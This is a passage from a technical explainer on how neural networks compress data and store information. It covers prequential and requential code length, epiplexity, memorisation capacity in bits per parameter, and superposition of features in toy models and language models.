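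They tested this on small networks with invented tasks, such as fitting lines and waves or working out a secret code from hints, as in Mastermind. For comparison, they trained otherwise identical networks to reproduce examples already in the prompt. The networks trained to predict the next item did better on new cases when the prompt contained few examples, but the two kinds did equally well when it contained many. Given 15 points from a noisy curve, the comparison networks fitted needlessly complicated curves, while the others stayed closer to the true one.

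The results also show that the training objective alone is not enough. With plenty of data, an ordinary network trained from scratch on each Mastermind game did better than in-context learning. GPT-4 did worse at Mastermind than a rule that ignored the guesses and used only how often each answer had appeared, though GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence about current models.

Elmoznino and colleagues point out that a full account has to charge for the learning procedure as well:

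total = L_preq(D; T) + K(T)

K(T) is the length of the shortest program that describes the learning procedure T. For an untrained network, this is small. But when a language model reads a prompt, the learning procedure is the trained network, including everything it learned from its training data. Chinchilla's raw rate on Wikipedia is a prequential code length with K(T) left out. So although in-context learning is prequential coding, that doesn't justify leaving the trained model out of the code length.

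### Epiplexity

So far the learned model has been a cost. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* instead uses its length to measure how much structure there is to learn in the data. The definition starts with every program that can predict data X within a time limit T, and picks the one with the shortest total:

P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[−log₂ P(X)]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the possible data. The length of the program that minimizes the total, |P*|, is the epiplexity of the data. The remaining term, the average number of bits needed to encode the data with P*, is the time-bounded entropy. It measures what an observer with that much computing power can't predict.

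Random digits have almost no epiplexity, because the best program just gives every digit the same probability. A string such as 010101 also has very little, since a short program predicts it completely. Data has high epiplexity only if it contains many regularities worth describing.

Finding the best program is impractical, so researchers estimate its length by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods is the subtraction that gave 6,500 bits in the example. Among the kinds of data they tested, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by records of chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail.

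A chess experiment provides some evidence that epiplexity measures something useful. The researchers trained one network on games written as a list of moves followed by the final position, and another on the same games with the position first. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict but raised its epiplexity. The two networks did equally well on chess puzzles, but the one trained with the position first judged more accurately which side was ahead. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* stresses that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any given new task, because the structure a network has learned may be irrelevant to that task.

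A longer learned model isn't always a sign of better understanding either. The researchers tested this with a cellular automaton called rule 54, a row of 0s and 1s in which a short fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Repeating the rule produces complicated moving patterns. Networks that had to predict a distant state directly seem to have learned more and more facts about these patterns, and the estimated epiplexity at first rose with more computation. Past a certain amount of computation, a network that worked through the intermediate states became the better choice, and the estimate dropped abruptly, probably because that network had found the short rule itself.

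Someone who fully understood rule 54 would presumably know the short rule, so in this case the fall in epiplexity reflected a better understanding of the data. The researchers consider this case unusual and expect more computation to reveal more structure in most natural data.

### Why a larger network can be the better compressor

The 6,500 bits in the worked example are only an estimate. Alice can't send Bob a 6,500-bit file that would let him rebuild the network, because he needs all 20,500 bits of data to repeat the training. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* adds that subtracting one code length from another doesn't give a guaranteed upper limit on the length of the model's description.

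Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, developed a stricter method. It uses two networks, a teacher that trains on the real data and a student that Bob can reconstruct. At each step the student generates many candidate passages, using random numbers that Alice and Bob share. The teacher's probabilities determine which candidate to accept, and Alice sends only its number in the list. Both copies of the student then train on that passage. The cost is small when the networks agree, because Alice pays only for the difference between them:

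L_req ≈ KL(Q₁‖P₁) + KL(Q₂‖P₂) + …

Q₁ and P₁ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at the first step, and KL is again the penalty for using the wrong probabilities, here the student's instead of the teacher's. Bob never needs the teacher or the original data. In tests on networks with 100 million parameters, the code length per token was between a tenth and a hundredth of the prequential code length.

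Qiu and colleagues used this method to compare networks of different sizes at the same loss. The description got shorter as the number of parameters grew about a hundredfold. They link this to larger networks learning more from each example, and so needing less information from the data to reach a given loss. The ordinary prequential total can fall for the same reason. If a larger network took 8, 4, 3.2 and 3 bits per symbol on the four blocks in the example, its total would be 18,200 bits instead of 20,500, however many weights it had.

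The bit count leaves out the extra computation that the sender and receiver do to run larger networks, which gives those networks an advantage. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the result, and suggest that smaller models might also compress further with more computation. Their code describes the student, which only approximates the teacher. It also still counts the bits for information that the student learned early in training and later forgot. They calculate the length of the code without sending it, because finding suitable candidates would take far too long.

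A shorter description has consequences for generalisation. One standard theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model's error on new data is no more than:

training error + √((L(M) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

This version applies to error rates between 0 and 1 and assumes n independent training examples. With a million examples and δ = 0.01, a model whose description is 20,000 bits long can have an error rate on new data at most about 8 percentage points above its training error. If the description consists of a million weights at 16 bits each, the limit rises to more than 200 points, so it guarantees nothing. Qiu and colleagues used a related formula for language models and obtained guarantees that improved as the models grew.

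This is the best support the compression argument gets from counting the model's description as part of the compressed size. But the theorem covers only new data from the same source as the training data, and it applies to any mechanism with a short enough description.

### What the charge leaves out

The 6,500 bits in the worked example could store about 280 random seven-digit telephone numbers. If the data were a long series of messages in which the same 280 numbers kept recurring, each number would take far fewer bits to encode once the network had stored it. The loss would fall during training, and the prequential code would be shorter than the original data, even though no rule connected the numbers.

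Epiplexity has the same limitation. If the numbers recur often enough, the program that gives the shortest total length includes the list, so the list counts as structure. The measure identifies what is worth storing, which can include a table of unrelated facts.

None of these ways of charging for the model shows how the network arranges what it has learned, either. The same 6,500 bits could be stored in a few weights or spread over a billion, with many items sharing each weight.

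## Turning a parameter count into bits

A single weight can hold a whole dataset if it has enough digits. Suppose four photographs have the labels 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means "cat" and 0 means "dog". Written after a binary point, the labels form the number 0.1011, which in decimal is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 0.6875. A model with this one parameter can return every label by repeated doubling, because doubling a binary number moves its point one place to the right. The digit that crosses the point is the label:

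| Photograph | Number | Doubled | Label | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6875 | 1.375 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |

The model has one parameter however many photographs there are, but that parameter needs a binary digit for every arbitrary label. The model's description is therefore as long as the list of labels, plus a few lines of code for the doubling.

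Steven Piantadosi published a one-parameter fit of this kind in 2018. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, gives a smooth formula with one adjustable number, α:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

Here x is a data point's position in the list, and τ is the number of bits kept for each point. With the right α, the formula draws an animal, reproduces a recording of a voice saying "Hello world", or fills in a small colour picture. For 1,000 data points at eight bits each, α needs about 8,000 binary digits, or 2,400 decimal ones. Ordinary number formats hold far fewer digits, so Boué used special software. The formula also can't generalise, so it reproduces a time series up to the last stored point but doesn't predict how the series continues.

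### Networks with fewer weights than labels

Neural networks can use the same trick. Theorists say a network design can memorise N points if, for any labels given to the points, some setting of the weights returns all the labels. Older constructions needed parameters in proportion to N. *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that about N^(2/3) are enough. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) lowered this to about √N for ReLU networks, a standard type, and showed that it can't go much lower. Both results assume that no two points are extremely close together compared with the spread of the whole set.

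For a million points, N^(2/3) is 10,000 and √N is 1,000. These rates leave out constants, which can be large. Park and colleagues calculate that 0.7 million parameters would be enough to memorise the categories of a million images from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories.

The construction by Vardi and colleagues has three stages. For a million points with yes-or-no labels, and ignoring logarithmic factors, it works like this:

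1. The first layers turn each input into a position on a line, with all the positions at least two units apart.
2. The designer sorts the positions into about 1,000 groups of 1,000 and writes two very long whole numbers into the weights for each group. One strings together the positions of the group's points, and the other strings together their labels in the same order. The next layers find the pair of numbers for the group that contains the input.
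3. The last layers read through the first number until they reach the input's position, then read the label from the matching place in the second.

The third stage extracts digits much like the doubling of 0.6875, but each step needs new layers, so the network is very deep, though only 12 units wide. The one-number model needs fewer parameters because its code can repeat the same doubling as many times as necessary.

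The weights are few because they are long. Each group's label number has 1,000 binary digits, which makes a million digits for a million labels. The position numbers take up even more space, at 40 or more digits per point. Vardi and colleagues also prove that designers can trade the number of weights against their length. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, a million yes-or-no labels could take:

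| Number of weights | Bits per weight | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

*The Cost of Robustness* (2025) studies a harder version of the task, in which the network must also correctly label inputs near each point. One of its constructions again uses about √N parameters, with weights up to about √N bits long.

Weights in real networks usually have 32 bits or fewer. Park and colleagues point out that at any fixed precision, the number of weights has to grow in proportion to the number of arbitrary labels. The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, and Vardi and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training could find them.

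Park and colleagues trained image classifiers of different shapes, each with about 50,000 parameters. The deeper and narrower networks fitted their training images better, as the theory suggests. They also did better on new images of house numbers, but worse on new images from CIFAR-10. Being able to store more in the same number of parameters didn't reliably help them generalise.

### The counting argument

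No architecture can store arbitrary labels in fewer bits than the labels contain. If a network's weights take up b bits, they have at most 2^b possible settings. Each setting computes one function, so the network can compute at most 2^b different functions. There are 2^N possible lists of N yes-or-no labels, so a network that can return any of them needs at least N bits of weights.

This is also why no code could be expected to save more than a few bits on the random MNIST labels. With 990 bits of weights, a network can match at most 2^990 of the 2^1,000 possible lists of 1,000 labels, or one in 1,024. With 970 bits, it can match fewer than one in a billion. This limit depends only on the number of possible weight settings, not on how deep the network is or how many items share each weight.

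The same reasoning gives a minimum precision for the ImageNet example. A label chosen at random from 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits, so a million labels carry about 10 million bits. To store any such list, 0.7 million parameters need at least 14 bits each on average.

The argument assumes that the designer fixed the architecture before seeing the labels. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) points out that a designer could otherwise build a particular dataset into the architecture and have no trainable parameters. If the wiring depends on the data, the bits needed to describe it count too. In a network of 1,000 units, it takes about 20 bits to specify which two units a connection joins, in addition to the bits for its weight.

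Labels that follow a rule can take far fewer bits, as the string ABABAB did, which supports one part of the argument from compression. If a network returns far more bits of correct answers than its weights contain, and nobody built the answers into its design, the answers must have some structure that the network used. That structure could still be shallow, for example if 99% of the photographs showed cats.

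### How many bits a trained weight holds

The counting argument sets a maximum, and a trained network may store much less. In 2024 Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much factual knowledge networks store. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a random name, birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender, and turned these facts into short English biographies. Because the facts were random, a network had to store them and couldn't derive them from a rule. Each person's facts, excluding the name, carry about 47.6 bits.

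Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks modelled on GPT-2, with between 1 million and 500 million parameters, and estimated the knowledge in each from its log loss:

bits per parameter = N × (log₂ N₀ − name loss + log₂ S₀ − fact loss) / P

N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names, S₀ the number of possible combinations of facts, and P the parameter count. Each loss is the number of bits the network still needs to specify one person's name or facts. A network that guesses at random still needs all the bits, so it scores zero. The calculation leaves out the ordinary wording around the facts.

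When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the networks stored at least 2 bits per parameter at their peak, and none stored more than 2.3. Networks learned the facts almost perfectly if the dataset contained no more than about 1.8 bits per parameter. The names and facts for a million people come to about 55 million bits, so a network would need about 30 million parameters to learn them that well.

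The figure of 2 bits held for networks of different depths and widths, but it depended on how they were trained. With 100 presentations of each fact instead of 1,000, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk text, networks that saw each useful fact 100 times stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Using another language model to write 40 versions of each biography left the capacity almost unchanged.

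Allen-Zhu and Li also rounded the trained weights from 16 bits to 8, which had almost no effect on the stored knowledge. Rounding to 4 bits reduced that knowledge to about 0.7 bits per parameter. So at 8 bits per weight, a network can hold 2 bits of facts in every 8 bits of file. This is dense for a trained network, but the file is still four times as large as a compact list of the same facts, so having few parameters doesn't amount to compression when the facts are arbitrary.

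Later studies have found that the number of bits per parameter varies with the data and the training. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) tried to reproduce the 2-bit result with simple questions and answers but got about 1.6. *Local Redundancy* (2026) measured 1.7 for a network trained on time series and 1.0 for one trained on images. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 with random labels. Morris and colleagues estimated their networks' capacity at about 3.6.

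The number of bits per parameter depends heavily on which parameters are counted. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest network that could learn a set of random facts perfectly. They tuned the training carefully and showed networks each fact up to 40,000 times. In their largest test, a network with layers 19 numbers wide learned 49,920 facts, which contain about 700,000 bits. The network had 4,617 parameters by the usual convention, which leaves out the embedding table. That would be about 152 bits per parameter, far more than a 16-bit or 32-bit weight can hold.

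The embedding table accounts for the difference. It gives every name in the data its own row of adjustable numbers, and in this test it contained 99% of the parameters. When Basareh and colleagues included it in the count, they found between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest datasets, close to the 2024 figure.

They also tested facts that followed from other facts. In one dataset, every relation held in both directions, as it does between siblings. Carefully trained networks could learn these datasets with narrower layers than random facts required. With less tuning, the networks needed the same width for both. Needing a larger network may therefore reflect poor training as much as a lack of structure in the data.

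A network's capacity also depends on the precision of its weights. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained networks from scratch on similar biographies, with weights at different precisions. Networks with 8-bit weights kept more than 92% of the capacity of 16-bit networks at sizes up to 25 million parameters, and 75% at 50 million. They also tested ternary weights, which take only three values and so can hold at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits each. At 25 million parameters, the ternary networks ended with 9% of the measured capacity of 16-bit networks, though their average log loss was only about 0.66 bits per token higher.

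Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced the drop to unstable training. The ternary networks had stored more earlier in training, and a different learning-rate schedule raised their final capacity 2.7 times. The late drop came from the birth month, which the networks had never learned to predict, while their other predictions hardly changed. Since the measure adds up the losses on all the facts, very bad predictions of one item can offset knowledge of the others in the total.

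### Many weights with a short description

A network with a huge number of parameters can also have a short description. In prequential coding, for example, a short program and a random seed can exactly specify a billion starting weights for the untrained network.

Reusing weights has a similar effect. A looped language model passes its input through the same layers several times, so running two layers six times gives a network 12 layers deep with the weights of two. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) tested such networks on nested arithmetic problems with up to 24 operations. Two layers run once solved 7.5% of the hardest problems, and the same two layers run six times solved 78.0%. An ordinary network with 12 separate layers solved 34.8%.

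In a repeat of the biography test, looped and ordinary networks both stored about 2 bits per parameter, so looping didn't help with random facts. Reusing weights lets a short description produce a longer calculation, which is useful when the answers follow from a procedure, but it doesn't increase capacity for unrelated facts.

Most trained networks don't have such an obvious short description. Delétang and colleagues saved little space with gzip because it has to preserve every weight exactly. A user usually needs only a network that predicts about as well, so the network can be compressed much further. Engineers can round the weights to fewer bits (quantisation) or set unimportant weights to zero (pruning).

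A pruned network's file has to record which weights remain, as well as their values. Eight billion ternary weights at 1.58 bits each would take up about 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. But *Scaling Post-Training Ternarisation to Qwen3-8B* (2026) points out that a working file also needs scaling factors, masks, embeddings and other data.

The change that further training makes to a network can be especially compact. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier result for RoBERTa, a language model with about 335 million parameters. Adjusting the model along 200 directions in the space of its weights reached 90% of the performance of full retraining on a new task. These 200 numbers describe only the change, so using them still requires the original model.

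### Measuring how precisely the weights must be set

Urdshals and colleagues connect description length to singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different parameter settings can give the same predictions. For example, a model that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, has two parameters, but only their product affects the output. Setting a = 2 and b = 3 therefore gives the same predictions as setting a = 1 and b = 6.

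To describe a network well enough, Alice has to single out some setting whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the best one. The larger the share of possible settings that qualify, the fewer bits she needs. For small ε, and leaving out a smaller logarithmic term, the cost is:

bits needed ≈ λ log₂(1/ε) + a constant

The number λ is called the learning coefficient. If every parameter has a separate effect, λ is half the parameter count, so two such parameters give λ = 1. The model that uses only the product ab has λ = 1/2 when that product is 6. Making the tolerance four times as strict requires two more bits when λ = 1 and one more when λ = 1/2.

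More data makes it worthwhile to set the weights more precisely. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, for n independent examples from a source the network can represent exactly, some two-part code is longer than the ideal code by about λ log₂ n bits, where λ is the learning coefficient. With a million examples and a million separate parameters, λ is 500,000 and the excess is about 10 million bits. If the same network had a learning coefficient of 5,000, the excess would be about 100,000 bits. The formula holds as n becomes very large, so it doesn't give an exact file size for a real language model.

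They then tested the connection on Pythia, a family of public language models with saved copies from many stages of training. They rounded each copy's weights more and more coarsely until its loss rose by 0.5, then compared the precision left at that point with an estimate of the copy's learning coefficient. Over a large part of training, the two rose together almost in a straight line (R² = 0.98). This is good evidence that the coefficient tracks compressibility, though the estimates depend on the settings used to calculate them, and nobody knows the true coefficients of models this large.

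Each Pythia model had the same parameter count throughout training, but its weights needed more precision as training went on. Copies saved early in training were the easiest to compress, probably because they had learned the least. A short model description is therefore evidence of an efficient solution only when the model also predicts well.

### What to ask for instead of a parameter count

Someone who hears that a model holds a great deal of knowledge in few parameters can ask for four things:

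1. **The size of the complete file in bits.** This should include the embeddings, any scaling factors, the positions of the remaining weights in a pruned network, and any program that generates weights.
2. **The loss of performance at that size.** The ternary networks show why it helps to test individual facts as well as average log loss.
3. **The file size of the alternatives.** A model with half as many parameters is no smaller if each one takes up twice as many bits.
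4. **The amount of independent information in the answers.** A million answers about who is whose sibling contain at most half a million separate facts, because each answer also gives its reverse.

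## How superposition fits many features into few dimensions

A network's width is an even worse guide to its size in bits than its parameter count is. As a network processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and the width is the length of that list. A list of 1,000 activations marks a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. Networks often represent a feature of the input, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in that space. The more strongly the feature is present, the further the point lies in that direction.

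If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer with 1,000 dimensions could represent only 1,000 features. Superposition fits in more by using directions that are nearly at right angles. This works because most features are absent from most inputs, so two features with slightly overlapping directions rarely interfere with each other.

### Two features in one dimension

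In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest possible case. A network records two features, f₁ and f₂, in a single number, h. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and the network sets h = f₁ − f₂. To read the first feature, it applies ReLU to h, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. To read the second, it applies ReLU to −h.

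| f₁ | f₂ | h | Reading of f₁ | Reading of f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is wrong. If each feature is on 1% of the time, independently of the other, both are on once in 10,000 inputs. The network could instead record the first feature perfectly and always read the second as off, but then it would be wrong once in 100 inputs. Sharing the dimension gives fewer errors as long as each feature is on less than half the time.

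The ReLU is essential here. A linear readout, which can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant, never explains more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are.

### Five features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) found that small trained networks can fit five features into two dimensions by arranging them as a regular pentagon. Each feature is an arrow from the centre to one corner, with 72° between neighbouring arrows.

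The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's arrow, multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. For two arrows of length one, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbouring features therefore overlap by cos 72° = 0.31, and the others by cos 144° = −0.81. These overlaps cause interference, the error that one feature adds to the reading of another.

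Numbering the corners in order gives these readings before any threshold:

| Features that are on | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the network counts a feature as on if its reading is above 0.5. It then gets the first two rows right but makes three mistakes in the third, where it misses both features that are on and counts feature 2 as on when it is off. No threshold would get the third row right, because feature 2 has the highest reading.

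A better readout can't always help either. Features 1 and 3 at full strength produce the same activations as feature 2 alone at a strength of 0.62, so if features can have any strength, no readout can distinguish the two cases. The last row has the same problem, since turning on all five features produces the same activations as turning on none.

This matters more when features are often on together. If each of the five features is on 5% of the time, independently, two or more are on together for only 2.3% of inputs. If each is on half the time, that rises to 81%, and the pentagon is nearly useless.

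The trained networks used a slightly different threshold. They subtracted a small constant from each reading before the ReLU, which removed the weak interference from neighbours. They also lengthened the arrows to make up for the lost signal.

Shi and colleagues show that no other arrangement of five arrows of length one in a plane has a smaller total squared overlap than the pentagon, so its interference isn't due to a poor layout. With more dimensions, the typical overlap can shrink to about 1/√m in m dimensions, which is about 0.03 for 1,000 dimensions. The number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

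The number of features active at once limits superposition, because their interference adds up. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, a 2026 paper, proves that a linear readout can read exponentially many features, but that the width has to grow roughly as the square of the number active at once, so doubling that number takes about four times the width. With the more elaborate, non-linear readouts of compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, doubling it takes only about twice the width.

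### When training produces superposition

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether networks would learn such arrangements without anyone building them in. They generated inputs x made up of n features. Each feature was zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the n features into m activations and then reconstruct them:

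h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with one column for each feature, and that column is the feature's direction. The same table, turned on its side, reads the features back. The constants b allow the network to subtract weak interference. Training reduced the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

loss = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², averaged over the inputs

With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, the network kept more features as they became sparser. When the features were always on, it gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged in two opposite pairs like the pair in the one-dimensional example. At 90% it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, networks kept only as many features as they had dimensions.

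Training balances the error from dropping a feature, which occurs every time the feature appears, against the error from superposing it, which occurs mainly when the feature coincides with others. Sparsity reduces the second error relative to the first. The feature's importance also affects the outcome. In a test with two features and one dimension, Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first. Depending on importance and sparsity, the network dropped the second feature, superposed it or gave it the whole dimension, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes.

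In most of these experiments the features were independent random numbers, so there was no rule connecting them for the network to learn, but superposition still appeared. When Elhage and colleagues made pairs of features appear together, networks without room for both sometimes merged a pair into one feature. Merging uses a regularity in the data, but it loses the difference between the two features.

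These are tiny networks with artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues themselves describe it as very unclear how much carries over to real ones.

### Width and loss in language models

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that superposition helps explain why wider language models predict better. A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and more abstract concepts too, with at most a few thousand dimensions.

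They adapted the 2022 toy model so that some features appeared more often than others, and used a training setting that pushes the weights up or down to control the amount of superposition. With weak superposition, the network kept the most common features and dropped the rest. Its loss came from the dropped features, so the benefit of extra width depended on how steeply frequency fell from the most common features to the rarest.

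With strong superposition, the network represented nearly all the features, and the loss came from interference between them. This loss fell in proportion to 1/m, where m is the network's width, for many different patterns of feature frequency. Typical overlaps between features are about 1/√m, and the squared error depends on the square of the overlap, which is about 1/m. Doubling the width therefore halves this part of the loss. The rule no longer holds when a few features are far more common than the others.

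Liu and colleagues then examined four families of public models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and measured the overlaps in the last layer, which turns activations into token probabilities. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. They also fitted the models' losses to this formula:

loss = C / m^α + a part that does not depend on width

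The toy model predicts α = 1. The fit gave 0.91 ± 0.04, and published results for the Chinchilla models implied 0.88 ± 0.06.

This is a good match for such a simple theory, but it is indirect evidence. Wider models usually also have more layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rest of the network contributes to the loss. Shi and colleagues caution that measuring the last layer doesn't show what causes the loss to fall throughout the network.

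If this theory of superposition is right, a shorter compressed file is weaker evidence that a model has found new rules in the text. The log loss is the code length of the data, so a wider model could produce shorter files partly because its features interfere with each other less, even if it has found no new rules.

### What superposition saves

Superposition saves dimensions, but every feature still has its own column of weights. The pentagon's table has two rows and five columns, and therefore ten weights. A sixth feature would add two more. A table for 50,000 tokens at a width of 1,000 has 50 million weights, and each additional token adds 1,000.

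The larger saving is in the layers that work on the activations. A layer that turns 1,000 activations into 1,000 new ones has a million weights. If each of the 50,000 tokens had its own dimension, the same kind of layer would have 2.5 billion.

The directions may take few bits to describe. Many theoretical designs choose them at random, so a short program and a seed could generate all of them. But the network also has to encode what each feature responds to and what effect it should have. If the features are unrelated, that information can't come from the same short program.

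*Circuits in Superposition*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, similarly concludes that the number of small networks that fit into one large network depends on the small networks' total parameter count, not their number of neurons (units that each produce one activation). The original design let errors grow too much from layer to layer, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* presents a corrected version.

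### The cost of computing with superposed features

The smaller layer can't do everything the 2.5-billion-weight layer could. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) works out how small a network can be if it has to calculate with superposed features as well as store them.

In the main task, the inputs are on/off features, and each output is the logical AND of a particular pair of inputs. The network is given a list of m′ pairs, and its outputs must follow the list's order. The architecture is fixed in advance, so it must be able to handle any such list with suitable weights.

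They prove an upper bound by designing a network that does the job. Its central technique works like this:

1. Assign each output a random set of neurons. The sets are small and can overlap.
2. Connect both of the output's inputs to every neuron in its set, so that each input adds 1 when it is on.
3. Subtract 1 from every neuron and apply ReLU. The neurons in the set now show 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, apart from interference from overlapping sets.
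4. Average over the set to weaken the interference, then use a threshold to remove what remains.

Inputs that feed many outputs need a different arrangement. Up to constant factors, the full design uses √m′ · log m′ neurons and m′ · (log m′)² parameters, with a constant number of bits per parameter on average. It gives exact answers when at most two inputs are on. The required network size grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can be on at once.

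Again leaving out constants, the parameters must contain at least m′ · log m′ bits. This lower bound follows from the same counting argument that limits how many arbitrary labels a network can store. With 1,000 inputs, 499,500 pairs are possible. Specifying 10,000 different pairs in a particular order takes about 19 bits per pair, or about 189,000 bits in total, so the weights need at least that many.

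This is a bound on information because it comes from counting how many different tasks the weights must be able to specify, regardless of how the network computes them. Adler and Shavit show that a bound of the same form holds even if the network gets a fixed fraction of the relevant inputs wrong, if that fraction is below half.

The limit on neurons is much looser. A layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² weights. With 8 bits per weight, a single layer of 154 neurons has room for the 189,000 bits, although that doesn't guarantee that such a layer could do the task. Four times as many outputs would need about four times as many bits in the weights but only twice as many neurons, so a network can have far fewer neurons than outputs.

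Representing m′ features can take as few as about log m′ dimensions, but computing with them requires a much larger network. Adler and Shavit conclude that the parameter count is a good estimate of how many features a network computes. This assumes that each parameter carries a limited number of bits and that the tasks are arbitrary.

The second condition matters because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the bound covers an architecture that must handle any list, and a network for one particular task can be smaller. For example, a list of every possible pair in numerical order has a very short description, and some designs compute all the pairs with fewer neurons than the bound would otherwise require. Regularity in the task reduces the number of bits the network needs, while superposition only affects where it stores them.

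### Do trained networks compute this way?

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. The evidence on whether training finds them has changed recently because of a dispute over one toy model, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025.

The model takes 100 inputs, most of them zero, and has to output the ReLU of each one. It has only 50 neurons. A simple strategy is to give 50 of the inputs a neuron each and ignore the other 50, which gives an average loss of 0.0833 per input. The trained model did better, so it seemed to be computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

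Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The model's architecture included a connection that carried a slightly scrambled copy of the inputs to the output. They showed that this was equivalent to training a simpler network on a different target:

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

The matrix M mixes a little of each input into the targets for the others. The advantage over the simple strategy disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues removed M, and also when they took a model trained with M and continued training it without M. Up to a point, more mixing produced a larger advantage. Most of the advantage seems to have come from approximating Mx, a linear task, although Bhagat and colleagues could not fully reconstruct how the model did this.

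A July 2026 follow-up with one of the same authors, *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), got a different result by changing the loss. It removed the mixing and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors instead of the square.

The change matters because higher powers penalise large errors more relative to small ones. Suppose one network has an error of 1 on half the inputs and none on the rest, while another has an error of 0.7 on all of them. Their average squared errors are almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.49. The averages of their errors' fourth powers are 0.50 and 0.24, so the second network does much better on that measure.

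With the squared error, the network again learned only half the functions. With the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well, and the simple strategy's loss was about 28 times as high as the network's. Each input activated five to seven neurons, and each neuron responded to 10 to 12 inputs. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second input's in every pair they tested.

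This is strong evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, at least in a small network with this loss. The answers were approximate, and the network consistently made its outputs too small, which limits interference with inactive outputs.

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) gives an example of saving neurons without saving parameters. In the standard setting, Newgas trained networks with 1,000 neurons to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, or 4,950 different pairs. The networks learned a dense solution in which every neuron contributes to every output. But the final layer, which reads out the answers, had 10 million weights, because Newgas deliberately limited only the number of neurons.

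*The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that several mechanisms can work with far fewer dimensions than features, so low width alone doesn't establish that a network is computing in superposition. A low average error can also mislead, since a layer in one of the paper's examples has an expected error rate below 10⁻²¹ across its outputs and still fails on most inputs.

### Lossy storage and lossless coding

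Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a way to measure superposition in networks whose features nobody knows in advance. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. They then calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activity, and from these shares an effective number of features:

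F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

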